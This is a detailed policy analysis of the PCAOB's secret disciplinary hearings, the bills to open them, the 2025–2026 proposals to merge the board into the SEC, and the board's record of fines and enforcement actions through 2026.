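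Hearings are harder to make public without also exposing the files. The reform bills would open hearings along with the related notices, orders and motions. Working papers and testimony used at an open hearing would lose their legal protection and could reach shareholders who are suing the firm. The accused can now prevent this by refusing a public hearing. If the bills passed, a firm's lawyers might advise its partners to tell inspectors less, because anything they said could later come up at a hearing.

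This is a better objection to the bills than the general argument about candour, but the board could address it without keeping charges secret. It could publish the charge and the result, and close the parts of a hearing that rely on sensitive files, as the bills would allow. Investors would still learn that their auditor faced a charge, though they would find it harder to judge whether the board had decided the case fairly.

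### A firm deciding whether to settle

A simple example shows how secrecy affects the choice between settling and litigating. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from auditing listed companies and keeps 30 percent of that, or $3 million, as profit. The board is ready to charge it over a deficient audit. The firm is looking five years ahead, and the other assumptions are as follows:

- The sanction is a $500,000 fine, whether the firm settles or loses. This is close to the average for 2025, based on the totals in Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.
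- Litigation takes two years and costs $1.5 million in legal fees.
- When a charge or sanction becomes public, clients who bring in 40 percent of the revenue leave. This costs the firm $1.2 million a year in profit.

The table gives the firm's total cost over the five years, ignoring interest.

| What the firm does | If charges are secret | If charges are public |
|---|---|---|
| Settles at once | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
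| Litigates and loses | $5.6 million | $8.0 million |
| Litigates and wins, and any lost clients return | $1.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Litigates and wins, but lost clients stay away | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |

If charges are secret, the firm does better financially by litigating than by settling, even when it is certain to lose. Litigating lets it keep its clients for two more years, which is worth $2.4 million, and costs $1.5 million in legal fees, leaving the firm $900,000 better off. Modesti described this incentive.

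If charges are public, the clients leave at the start whatever the firm does. A hopeless defence then costs the firm $1.5 million more than settling. If the lost clients would return after a win, litigating makes sense only when the firm's chance of winning is above about 37 percent, so firms would mostly drop weak defences but still litigate strong ones.

But if the clients would not return, winning would cost the firm $7.5 million and settling would cost $6.5 million. A firm that had done nothing wrong and knew it would win would still save $1 million by accepting a sanction. In that case, the profession's fear is justified, and a rise in settlements after a reform would not prove that the reform was working well.

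Both arguments assume that clients leave firms when charges become public. In this example, stalling is profitable only if publicity drives away clients who provide more than a quarter of the firm's revenue. If clients hardly react to charges, secrecy gives firms little reason to stall, but publicity does them little harm either. If clients react strongly, Modesti is right that secrecy encourages firms to stall, but Melancon is also right that publicity damages them. The most important questions are then how many charged auditors are innocent and whether their clients come back.

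The example uses a fine because expulsion is more complicated. A firm facing expulsion could lose all $3 million of its yearly profit, and the automatic stay lets it keep working while it appeals to the SEC. As long as the stay remained, the firm would have a strong reason to appeal even if its clients knew about the charge.

Settling may also have become slightly more attractive in July 2026, when the PCAOB's staff stopped routinely asking firms to promise not to deny the findings. A firm may keep more clients if it can settle and still tell them that the board was wrong.

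### Fifteen years of bills

An early draft of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act provided for open disciplinary hearings, but its supporters gave them up to win votes from both parties, according to The Trusted Professional's *Proposed Bill Would Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public*, which relies on a report by the legal news service Law360.

Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, and Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the first Senate bill in November 2011. It would have made hearings public unless the board ordered otherwise, so the accused would have lost their veto over public hearings. Representative Lynn Westmoreland, a Georgia Republican, sponsored a similar bill in the House. Doty (2012) thanked him and the committee's senior Democrat, Barney Frank, for that bill. It went to a subcommittee in January 2012 and advanced no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB3503*.

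That same month, the PCAOB's internal oversight office reported to the SEC's chair that secrecy was hampering enforcement, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Pushes for Public Proceedings against Auditors*. The report adds little independent evidence because the office is part of the PCAOB and largely repeated Modesti's arguments.

Reed and Grassley reintroduced their bill in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Garrett, a New Jersey Republican, sponsored a House version in 2016. A spokesman for Reed said in 2021 that the wording had never changed (Flook, 2021, *Senate Bill Would Open up PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings*). ProPublica's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2021* lists a committee hearing in September 2022 as the last action on the 2021 bill.

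The bills have had sponsors from both parties, so party politics does not explain their failure. Ho (2022), in *SEC Chair Gensler Gives Ambiguous Response to Whether PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Should Be Made Public*, thinks they probably failed because of lobbying by the AICPA and the Big Four. NASBA, whose members license accountants and investigate complaints against them, disagreed with the AICPA and urged Congress in 2013 to pass the reform.

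By 2022 the reform had also lost the open support of the regulators' leaders. In July of that year, at an event hosted by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, a moderator asked Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, whether Congress should make the proceedings public. Gensler first talked about robust investigations. When pressed, he recalled the debates of 2002, when he was advising Senator Paul Sarbanes on the law. He said Congress had taken a different approach with the PCAOB partly because the SEC and the Justice Department already existed. He did not say whether that was still a good reason.

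His explanation, like Melancon's point about referrals, depends on the SEC bringing the cases the public needs to hear about. A few days later the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, told Ho that she deferred to Congress. Goelzer and Doty had both campaigned for the change when they led the board.

Reed and Grassley tried again on 19 September 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025* (2025). Reed argued in a Senate statement that day that the lack of transparency "invites abuse". The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025*, lists no hearing or amendment since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Meanwhile, the PCAOB's staff moved towards less disclosure in July 2026 by adopting a narrower policy on naming clients.

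### What evidence would settle the dispute

The board holds much of the missing evidence and could publish some of it without naming anyone. Its staff disclosed in 2013 that they were litigating against 19 respondents, so it can evidently release totals. The most useful figure would be the share of charged auditors whom the hearing officer, the board or the SEC eventually cleared. Melancon's warning would deserve much more weight if a third of charges failed than if almost all led to sanctions that survived appeal, in which case secrecy would mainly protect auditors who broke the rules. To help show whether investors lost anything by not knowing about the charges, the board could also report how many audits charged auditors signed while their cases were secret, and how many of those clients later had to correct their accounts.

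Lynn Turner, the SEC's former chief accountant, told Ho in 2022 that making the SEC's proceedings public had brought "no negative consequences for investors and the public". The profession, though, is concerned about what happens to auditors who turn out to be innocent. Researchers could use the SEC's public cases to count how many clients left each auditor after a charge, and how many returned when the SEC dropped the case or lost it. This would test the most important assumption in the example above.

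Modesti's claim that secrecy encourages auditors to stall can also be tested. If it is right, the SEC's cases against auditors should have settled faster after the agency made its proceedings public in the late 1980s. The comparison would be imperfect, because the SEC's caseload and penalties may have changed at the same time.

Evidence on candour will be harder to find, but a court ruling offers one possible test. In 2014 a federal court in New Mexico concluded, in *SEC v. Goldstone*, that the SEC could disclose confidential PCAOB files in its own lawsuits. Morris thought the court had misread the Act and warned that firms would become less cooperative. If his warning was right, inspectors should have noticed firms becoming more guarded after 2014. If they noticed no change, that would be only weak evidence against him, because the ruling came from a single trial court, which did not order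 the SEC to hand over the files.

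## Arguments for keeping the board separate and for moving it into the SEC

The bills to open the PCAOB's hearings stalled in committee, but in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a proposal to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. A ruling on Senate procedure stopped it a month later. Supporters of a merger think the board spends too freely and that nobody holds it properly to account. Opponents doubt that the SEC could do the work, and many also value the board's separation from the government.

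### How the 2025 proposal failed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a merger bill in May 2024, according to *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (Blocker, 2025). The bill would have created an Office of Public Accounting Oversight inside the SEC to take over the board's functions. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, also called for a merger, according to *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator* (Bramwell, 2025).

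Republicans did not have the 60 Senate votes that most contested bills need, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass changes to federal spending and revenue. Congress had told the House Financial Services Committee to find at least $1 billion of deficit reduction over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The committee's chairman, French Hill, put the abolition of the PCAOB into a package that also cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's budget. The committee approved the package on 30 April by 30 votes to 22, CFO Dive reported.

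Hill's text on the PCAOB, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Committee Print* (2025), ran to about two pages. It told the SEC to choose a transfer date no more than a year after the bill became law, and it dealt with the board's work as follows:

- **Duties:** The SEC would take over the board's powers, and the existing auditing standards would stay in force until the SEC changed them.
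- **Fees:** Companies and broker-dealers would stop paying the accounting support fee, and uncommitted fee money would go to the Treasury.
- **Staff:** The SEC could offer PCAOB employees equivalent jobs but did not have to. It could not pay them more than its own highest-paid employee in a similar post.
- **Pending cases:** Before the transfer date, the board would refer its disciplinary cases to the SEC or other regulators.

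Congress's budget office estimated that moving the board into the SEC would reduce the deficit by $771 million over ten years, even though the board costs the federal government nothing. The estimate treats the support fee as an indirect tax. Companies that no longer pay it have higher taxable profits, so they pay more income tax. The CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, told Senate leaders that the assumed gain was 25 percent of the fee. On a budget of about $400 million, that is roughly $100 million a year. The estimate leaves out what the SEC would spend on overseeing auditors, because later annual spending bills would fund it.

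A group of academics and former board members, including Daniel Goelzer and James Doty, called the saving illusory. Acito, Asay, Bailey and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* that either companies would pay for the same work through new SEC fees, or taxpayers would pay for it and the deficit would rise.

The House passed the whole package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The Senate Banking Committee's draft of 6 June was harsher because it would have barred the SEC from funding its new work with fees on securities trades, which provide most of the agency's money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). The SEC's budget request had set aside up to $100 million for the PCAOB's duties, about a quarter of the board's spending. Senator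 Chris Van Hollen told the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, that the resources were "not there", although Atkins expected to obtain the money (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*).

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is incidental to a change in policy. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, found that the PCAOB provision broke the rule. The office of Senator Jeff Merkley, the Budget Committee's senior Democrat, announced the decision. According to the Journal of Accountancy, she considered the provision a policy change rather than a budget change. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Escapes GOP Bid to Scrap the Enron-era Agency* (2025) reported that keeping the provision would have taken 60 votes, and that the Banking Committee released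 a text without it a week after her decision.

MacDonough had no say in whether a merger was a good idea, and Congress had barely discussed the question. Five law professors complained in *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that Congress had come close to abolishing the board without holding hearings.

### The case for a merger

Senate Republicans listed the merger among "efficiencies and cost savings" in a Senate Banking Committee summary and said little more. Christina Ho, who sat on the board from November 2021 to January 2026, made a much fuller case for it in *Reforming the PCAOB*, an article in the Summer 2026 issue of the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*.

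Her main complaint is about how the PCAOB is funded. A federal agency usually has to ask Congress for its budget each year, and an industry body depends on members who can object to their dues. The PCAOB instead charges more than 8,400 public companies, which have little say over what it spends. Its budget grew by 40 percent over the four budgets from 2022 to 2025. By then it exceeded that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices the American derivatives market, while the PCAOB oversees about 1,500 audit firms.

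Christina Ho also objects to the chair's power over the other four members. The board's bylaws make the chair its chief executive as well, and only the chair can call a meeting. She thinks investors would criticise a listed company run this way, and many investors press companies to split the two jobs. A 2021 report commissioned by the SEC found that the role of the other members had been unclear since the board began.

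Third, she criticizes the board's priorities. Between January 2022 and March 2025, about 27 percent of its enforcement orders dealt with minor infractions such as late forms, and these produced only 6 percent of the fines. Inspectors also reported more deficiencies while fewer companies had to correct their accounts. She infers from this that inspectors fault auditors for missing paperwork even when the audit reached the right conclusion.

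These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A late-form case probably takes far less staff time than a case about a failed audit, so 27 percent of the orders may account for much less than 27 percent of the effort. Companies correct their accounts only when somebody finds an error, and inspections may be one reason there are fewer errors to find.

Under a merger, Congress would control the budget through its annual spending bills, and the SEC and the board would no longer duplicate administrative work. The Administrative Procedure Act would also apply to audit oversight, which would address part of the accounting profession's complaint about due process. The House had allowed one year for the change, but Christina Ho would allow up to three, with the board serving as an adviser at first.

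Her argument about money has a gap, because the SEC approved every budget she criticises. She calls its authority over them "nominal", but the budget fell by 9 percent for 2026, after the SEC's leadership changed. The commissioners of 2022 to 2025 seem to have allowed the growth because they wanted a bigger board. A merger would have put those same commissioners directly in charge of the spending, with Congress as the only new check.

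The latest merger bill may not give Congress that role. Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced the SEC Reform and Restructuring Act in June 2026 with Huizenga among her co-sponsors. According to her office's *Section-by-Section* summary, companies would keep paying the support fee, which would instead fund an office inside the SEC. The SEC would set that office's budget itself.

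Under current law, the board's fees are not public money and the board does not need appropriations from Congress. The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9329* (2026), removes the board's exemption from appropriations. But its sentence on the legal status of the new office's fees is unfinished, and reads only "Accounting support fees and other receipts of the Office". If Congress passed the bill in this form, lawyers could argue about whether the SEC needed permission to spend the money. A merger on those terms might preserve the funding arrangement that Christina Ho most dislikes.

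### Changes that need no new law

Much of Christina Ho's plan could go ahead while the board stays separate. She proposes that the board amend its bylaws so that the full board appoints and can dismiss a chief executive, and any member can call a meeting. This looks like her least controversial idea. The extra salary for a chief executive would be small compared with the $1 million saved by recent cuts to board members' pay.

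She would also have the board appoint a group of accountants with recent experience of auditing public companies to draft new standards, especially on technology. She thinks the board's own staff know too little about how auditors use artificial intelligence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows such a group, and her plan requires its members to be free of conflicts of interest. But people with recent experience will mostly come from the firms that must follow the standards, and some will hope to go back. Her proposal would restore some of the influence the profession had before 2002.

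She wants the board to inspect a firm's quality-control system first and, if the system works, review fewer individual audits. In 2024 inspectors reviewed 930 audits at 232 firms. The change would save time, but inspectors learn whether a system works partly by checking audits done under it. If they check too few, they may end up assessing the firm's written procedures rather than how well its auditors follow them.

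Finally, she proposes that the SEC take over the board's enforcement work, which it can do by rule. She expects the SEC to spend less effort on late forms and more on audits that missed fraud.

Other critics of the board want to protect it from politics as well as reform it. The 2026 Bloomberg Government commentary *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* blames "regulatory whiplash" on priorities that change with each administration, and argues that audit firms cannot plan investments around them. It cites Christina Ho's figure that the number of American firms registered with the board fell about 25 percent between 2021 and December 2025. Moving the board's work into the SEC would not obviously make priorities more stable, since the SEC's own priorities change when the president's party does.

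### The case for a separate board

Erica Williams, then the board's chair, argued against the merger on practical grounds on 29 April 2025, the day before the committee voted. She said the inspections the Act requires take at least 480 experienced staff. The board's inspectors had an average of 22 years' experience and spoke 33 languages between them. The SEC would have had to recruit them or train replacements during a shortage of accountants, and Williams warned that the disruption could last for years.

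Wolfe, an SEC official, told a conference that the SEC already shared responsibility for enforcement with the PCAOB but would take on standard-setting and inspections for the first time, Thomson Reuters reported.

Christina Ho thought the fears about staffing were overdone. The International Accounting Bulletin reported that she told the Financial Times the SEC pays better than several other agencies and has had no trouble attracting people. But an inspector deciding whether to move would compare the SEC's offer with a PCAOB salary or a job at an audit firm. Hill's text capped pay at the SEC's level, so the SEC could not have matched a better offer. Williams had the stronger argument, at least for a transfer within one year.

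Williams also warned that the move could disrupt inspections abroad. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, and in many of them it needs an agreement with the local authorities. None of these agreements allows the board to transfer its rights to the SEC. China had blocked full inspections for years before it signed one, and she feared that new negotiations would give China a chance to back out.

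The CFA Institute said this could affect investors because, under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, companies can be removed from American exchanges if the PCAOB cannot inspect their auditors for several years in a row. The institute also said that more than half of the board's inspections were of foreign firms, but the share in 2024 appears to have been about a third. Acito and colleagues counted 78 foreign firms inspected that year, and Christina Ho put the total at 232. Losing access to foreign firms would still be serious, because they also audit the overseas subsidiaries of American companies.

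Wagner's bill tries to solve the problem with a clause stating that nothing in the merger invalidates the existing agreements, which her office says would remain "fully valid". But the clause would settle the matter only for American courts, and a foreign government that signed with a nonprofit corporation could still refuse to admit inspectors from a federal agency. The bill allows two years before the PCAOB closes, which would give the SEC some time to negotiate.

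Opponents of the merger also point to the SEC's record before 2002, when it was responsible for overseeing auditors. The CFA Institute argues that Congress created the PCAOB because the SEC had done this badly. John Coates, a former general counsel of the SEC, told a House subcommittee that the agency was "underfunded and over-tasked" in that period. This history is relevant to the 2025 proposals, which removed the support fee without replacing it. It is a weaker argument against a merger that keeps the fee and moves the inspectors to the SEC, because the SEC had neither before 2002.

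The institute also argues that America has had no repeat of Enron, while countries without independent audit regulators have had scandals such as Carillion and Wirecard. This is poor evidence. Britain had a separate audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, when the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. Another example, the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, was listed in New York, and its fraud came out while China was still blocking PCAOB inspections. That case supports the narrower point about access to foreign auditors better than the general argument.

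The audit firms did not campaign for either side. Julie Bell Lindsay, who leads the Center for Audit Quality, said only that "oversight models may evolve" and that the profession should stay accountable. The CFA Institute took the firms' silence as support for the merger. That reading may be right, since the firms had complained loudly about Williams's standards and fines. But they also had reason to fear years of confusion over which rules applied to them.

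### Whether a merger would make charges public

Moving the board into the SEC might make the board's disciplinary cases public, since the SEC's own cases against auditors are, but the texts of the merger proposals leave this unclear. Senator Jack Reed's bills to open the board's cases to the public never passed.

Hill's 2025 proposal kept section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but replaced every reference to the board with one to the SEC. The section's secrecy rules would therefore have applied to the SEC whenever it used the powers it inherited from the board. The SEC would also have kept its older powers to bring public cases against the same auditors, so it could have chosen a secret or a public procedure for each case. It would probably have preferred the public procedure, which its lawyers already knew, but the proposal did not require it to.

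The automatic stay would presumably have disappeared in either case, because there would have been no board decisions left for the SEC to review.

Wagner's 2026 bill repeals section 105 and requires the SEC to write "fair procedures" for disciplining auditors. But it keeps all the PCAOB's rules in force as SEC rules, including Rule 5203, which closes disciplinary hearings to the public. Hearings would therefore stay closed after the merger until the SEC amended that rule, which it could do without asking Congress, just as it opened its own proceedings against accountants in the late 1980s.

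The repeal would also end the legal privilege for a firm's exchanges with inspectors, a privilege that Reed's bills would mostly keep. The SEC can make a rule requiring its staff to keep files confidential, but the rule probably cannot stop a court from ordering a firm to produce its own copies. If so, Wagner's bill would remove the privilege that protects firms' candour with inspectors on the first day and leave the secrecy of charges to be dealt with later.

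Christina Ho's proposal to move only enforcement into the SEC might be the surest way to make charges public. The SEC could bring new cases under its own public procedures, while section 105 would still protect what firms tell the board's inspectors. Ho recommends the move for other reasons, and her article does not discuss secrecy. However, auditors would lose the SEC as an outside check on the board's sanctions. If the SEC brought every case itself, an auditor's first fully independent hearing would be in a federal court.

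### How much independence the board could lose

The two sides rely on opposite views of the SEC's power over the board. Acito and colleagues argued that because the SEC already controls the board's members, budget and rules, a merger is not needed to save money, so its real purpose must be political. But if the SEC's control is that complete, the board has little independence for a merger to take away. Christina Ho's case for a merger depends on the SEC's control being weak, because otherwise there would be nothing for a merger to fix.

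Since the House vote, new SEC leadership has replaced the board's chair and members and approved a smaller budget, all without a new law. These changes complicate the arguments on both sides, because the SEC could evidently restrain the board when it wanted to, even though the board was separate.

Because the board is separate, the SEC still has to change its direction publicly, by appointing members, approving a budget or voting on a rule. Wagner's bill would replace the five members with one official, the SEC's chief accountant, who works for the commission. Disagreements would then mostly stay within the SEC. Christina Ho publicly opposed several of Williams's initiatives while she was a board member, and the SEC's chief accountant would find it much harder to oppose the SEC's chairman in public.

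The Act also sets some requirements regardless of what the SEC's leadership wants, including how often the board must inspect each firm. Wagner's bill replaces the section on inspections with a requirement for "a continuing program of inspections", without a schedule or a duty to publish reports. The board's existing rules would cover both at first, but a later commission could amend them. Losing these statutory requirements may matter more than losing the board itself, and Congress could avoid that loss by applying them unchanged to the SEC's new office.

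The PCAOB's legal form as a nonprofit corporation gives it little protection in Washington, but it can be useful abroad. The CFA Institute says the PCAOB's separation from the American government mattered to China when it agreed to inspections. A government may admit a nonprofit's inspectors but object to letting another state's officials read its companies' records, even if those officials appoint the nonprofit's board.

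### Proposals at the end of 2026

The House Financial Services Committee approved Wagner's bill on 30 June by 28 votes to 23. On 3 September it sent its report to the full House, making the bill available for a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026). As an ordinary bill, it would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

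Hill has also proposed a smaller change with Senator Tom Cotton, a fellow Republican from Arkansas. Their bill would let a privately held broker-dealer hire an auditor not registered with the PCAOB if the broker-dealer has fewer than 150 employees and does not hold clients' assets, Roll Call (2026) reported. Hill introduced it in the House on 17 September. Cotton first became interested in the issue because of a four-person firm in Little Rock whose owner reported compliance costs of about $40,000 a year.

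The exemption would not have covered Bernard Madoff's firm, which held its clients' money, although opponents cite his fraud as a reason to reject the bill. A better objection is that the bill is too broad. When the committee considered an earlier version in 2018, its Democrats said that about 80 percent of firms fell below the employee limit and that inspectors often found problems in audits of firms without custody of client assets. Consumer groups added that the PCAOB could already adjust its requirements for small firms. If it can, the board could cut the Little Rock firm's costs without giving up oversight of its auditor.

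The bill has no Democratic co-sponsors, and a Senate aide told Roll Call that it would probably not move before the new Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Some of them want a tougher board. Gibson Dunn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, had urged the board earlier in 2026 to strengthen its standards, inspections and enforcement. A merger bill now has little chance of passing, but a law to protect the board from the SEC would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

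Changes are therefore more likely to come from the SEC and the board, which could adopt most of Christina Ho's second list without Congress. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, told a conference in June 2026 that it had three to five years to evolve before it risked "becoming obsolete", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026).

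## What the record of sanctions shows

By the end of 2025 the PCAOB had completed 538 enforcement actions and imposed $112.2 million in penalties, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The board imposed 76 percent of all the penalties in cases about audits while Erica Williams was chair, from January 2022 to July 2025. Different critics think the board was too lenient before her term, too concerned with trivial violations during it, and too lenient again afterward. Some of these complaints can be tested against the published orders, but the results depend on what counts as a case.

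### What counts as a case

Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses in litigation, studies the orders on the board's website. It classes about three quarters of them as "auditing actions", which cover breaches of the rules on auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. The rest concern registration, missing or late forms, and auditors who would not cooperate.

These categories do not separate serious cases from minor ones. If a firm's staff share answers to training tests, the board can charge the firm with poor quality control, and this counts as an audit case even if nobody has found fault with its audits. The board expelled James Gately, who never produced the records inspectors asked for, but his case would fall into the other category, alongside those of firms that filed a form late.

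Forman and Karageorge (2026), in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, a report from the consultancy Brattle Group, count the SEC's cases against auditors as well as the PCAOB's. They date an SEC case from the day the SEC brings it, but they have to date a PCAOB case from the day it ends, because the Act keeps it secret until then. If both regulators charged the same auditor on the same day and the auditor fought both cases, the two could appear in the statistics years apart.

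The two reports give the same number of completed PCAOB actions for each year from 2022 to 2025. Cornerstone Research's summary table lists 177 actions for Williams's term, but its yearly figures add up to 170. Its yearly figures for audit cases do add up to the table's total, 134, so they are a safer basis for comparison.

### Larger fines from 2022

| Year | All actions | Audit cases | Penalties in audit cases |
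|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 12 | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | $1.1 million |
| 2022 | 42 | 29 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 46 | 37 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 51 | 40 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 37 | 33 | $17.6 million |

The board imposed $25.4 million in audit-case penalties before 2022, based on subtracting the last four years from Cornerstone Research's totals. That is about $1.5 million a year over the 17 years starting in 2005, when the board published its first orders. Under Williams, it imposed about $23.5 million a year, nearly 16 times as much.

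The number of audit cases rose much less, from about 16 a year to 38. Most of the increase in penalties therefore came from larger fines. The average penalty per audit case rose from about $95,000 to about $620,000, although a single $25 million fine in 2024 accounts for much of that increase.

Medians are less sensitive to one large fine. Over the board's whole history, the median penalty in audit cases was $20,000 for a firm and zero for an individual. The individual median is zero because the board used to censure or bar many people without fining them. Under Williams, the median was $75,000 for a firm and $35,000 for an individual. The board fined 97 percent of the firms and individuals it sanctioned in audit cases during her term, compared with fewer than half outside it.

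Foreign auditors accounted for much of the increase. Before 2022 the board completed about 12 audit cases a year against American auditors and three against foreign ones. Under Williams it completed about 19 a year against each group, partly because a 2022 agreement let it inspect and investigate firms in China. Forman and Karageorge calculate that from 2022 to 2024 the PCAOB fined foreign auditors an average of $17.3 million a year and American auditors $5.0 million. Its largest fine on an American firm in those years was $3 million.

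Williams used powers to fine that the board had held since 2002, so earlier boards could have imposed much larger penalties, and the low totals before 2022 were at least partly a choice. But earlier boards also had less reason to impose large fines, because the SEC was handling the cases with the largest penalties. From 2018 to 2021 the SEC collected 93 percent of the money that the two regulators took from auditors, about $19 million a year. It also imposed six of the seven penalties of $10 million or more since 2018, including $50 million in 2019 and $100 million in 2022, both on American members of the large accounting networks. Big firms that broke the rules in those years therefore risked far larger penalties than the PCAOB's record suggests.

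### The 2019 count of Big Four cases

In 2019 the watchdog group POGO compared the board's inspection findings on the American Big Four with its disciplinary record. Over 16 years, the board's inspectors had cited 808 audits in which the firms lacked enough evidence for the opinions they signed. The board had brought 18 cases against the firms or their employees and fined the firms $6.5 million. POGO estimated that it could have fined them more than $1.6 billion.

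The estimate corresponds to a $2 million fine for each of the 808 audits, which is the most the Act originally allowed for an ordinary violation by a firm. The total is a theoretical maximum, because no regulator imposes the largest penalty every time. An inspection finding is not a proven violation, and the board would have had to investigate every audit and defend every fine on appeal. The $6.5 million also excludes what the firms paid the SEC.

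Even so, POGO's complaint holds under much more conservative assumptions. If only one finding in ten had deserved a fine, and the average fine had been $200,000, a tenth of the cap, the total would have been about $16 million, two and a half times what the board imposed. The comparison of 18 cases with 808 deficient audits is also stronger evidence than the $1.6 billion figure, because it requires no assumption about how large the fines should have been.

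Under Williams, the board fined the big networks heavily, but its largest penalties fell on their foreign members. This only partly addressed POGO's complaint, which was about the American firms.

### The fall in 2025

The board completed 37 actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024. Williams left on 22 July at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. By then the board had completed 28 of the year's 33 audit cases and imposed $17.3 million of the $17.6 million in audit-case penalties.

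The drop in cases may partly reflect when the staff tend to close them, and not only an abrupt change of policy. According to Cornerstone Research's quarterly figures, the board completed 18 audit cases in the first quarter of 2024 and 18 in the first quarter of 2025. It completed ten in the second half of 2024, when Williams was in charge throughout, and nine in the second half of 2025, including four in July before she left.

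The drop in penalties is harder to dismiss, though a few large fines make up most of these totals too. Four firms or individuals accounted for nearly two thirds of the money in 2025, so a single big case in the autumn would have changed the total substantially. The comparison with 2024 also depends on one $25 million fine that year. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about $10.5 million, well below the total for 2025.

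The median fine on a firm rose from $60,000 in 2024 to $175,000 in 2025. The 2025 median was $500,000 for firms accused only of poor quality control and $60,000 for firms accused only of breaking auditing standards, so the rise doesn't mean that the board punished bad audits more severely. Quality control cases often involve large foreign firms that can pay more. Forman and Karageorge report that five firms paid $1 million or more, four of them in cases where staff improperly shared answers. American auditors paid the PCAOB a total of only $1.3 million in 2025, and none paid more than $500,000.

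There were 37 actions in 2025, close to the average of 36 for 2020 to 2024. But that average combines two very quiet years with three very busy ones, and no single year was close to it. The 2025 total was a fifth below the average for 2022 to 2024 and about 60 percent above the 23 a year that Forman and Karageorge give for 2018 to 2021.

### Few orders in 2026

In February 2026 Forman and Karageorge predicted that the board would return to its earlier level of about 23 actions and $1.5 million in penalties a year. The board started 2026 well below that pace. The outgoing board announced two orders on 13 January. *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026) reports that the next came on 21 July, more than five months after the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office. In between, the board lifted five old bars on individuals. Gibson Dunn reports another order on 23 July,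 which brings the total to at least four by the end of July. The board had completed 31 by 22 July 2025.

The order of 21 July concerned Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm, and its managing partner. The firm had issued six audit opinions without the required review by a second accountant. To check revenue, its staff compared the clients' sales records with the clients' own invoices but did not establish whether the clients had done the work or received the money. In another audit, half of the client's assets were goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another business). The firm repeated the client's valuation using the client's assumptions, without testing whether they were reasonable.

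The board revoked the firm's registration, barred the partner and fined them a combined $60,000. Both can ask to return after two years. The sanctions came ten months after a September 2025 inspection report, in which inspectors found deficiencies in every audit they reviewed at the firm.

The board issued no press release about the Zhen Hui order. Its list of announcements, *All Auditor Updates*, contains no new sanctions between mid-August and 19 November, but the board may have posted orders without announcing them.

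Staff shortages may explain part of the decline. According to King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group*, written before the July orders, the enforcement director had left, other employees had left or gone to work for board members, and the division had shrunk. The board had also cut the division's budget. But when the PCAOB (2026) named George Demos, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, as enforcement director in June, Logothetis called detecting and deterring misconduct "an essential part" of the board's work.

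### What the board now wants to punish

In its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), published in July, the PCAOB proposed to focus enforcement on "significant violations that present meaningful risks to investors", audit integrity and American markets. It also promised to explain how it chooses cases and to agree with the SEC on which regulator should lead an investigation.

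The board approved the final plan on 19 November. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, says it targets misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. If that is an accurate paraphrase, the final plan is narrower than the draft, which referred to risk. An auditor who signs an opinion without checking the accounts puts investors at risk even if the accounts turn out to be correct. A regulator that waits for losses would miss that auditor, and would usually act only after investors had lost money.

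Nine days before it approved the plan, the board divided its enforcement staff into five units: strategic risk, super intelligence, global network firm, non-affiliated firm and international (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Having separate units for large networks and other firms might make it harder to make up the year's total with easy cases against small firms.

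The SEC may also take over some of the enforcement work. One board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that the SEC can sometimes act faster, partly because the automatic stay delays the PCAOB's sanctions. Gibson Dunn reports that in August the SEC announced a new unit for accounting and auditing cases.

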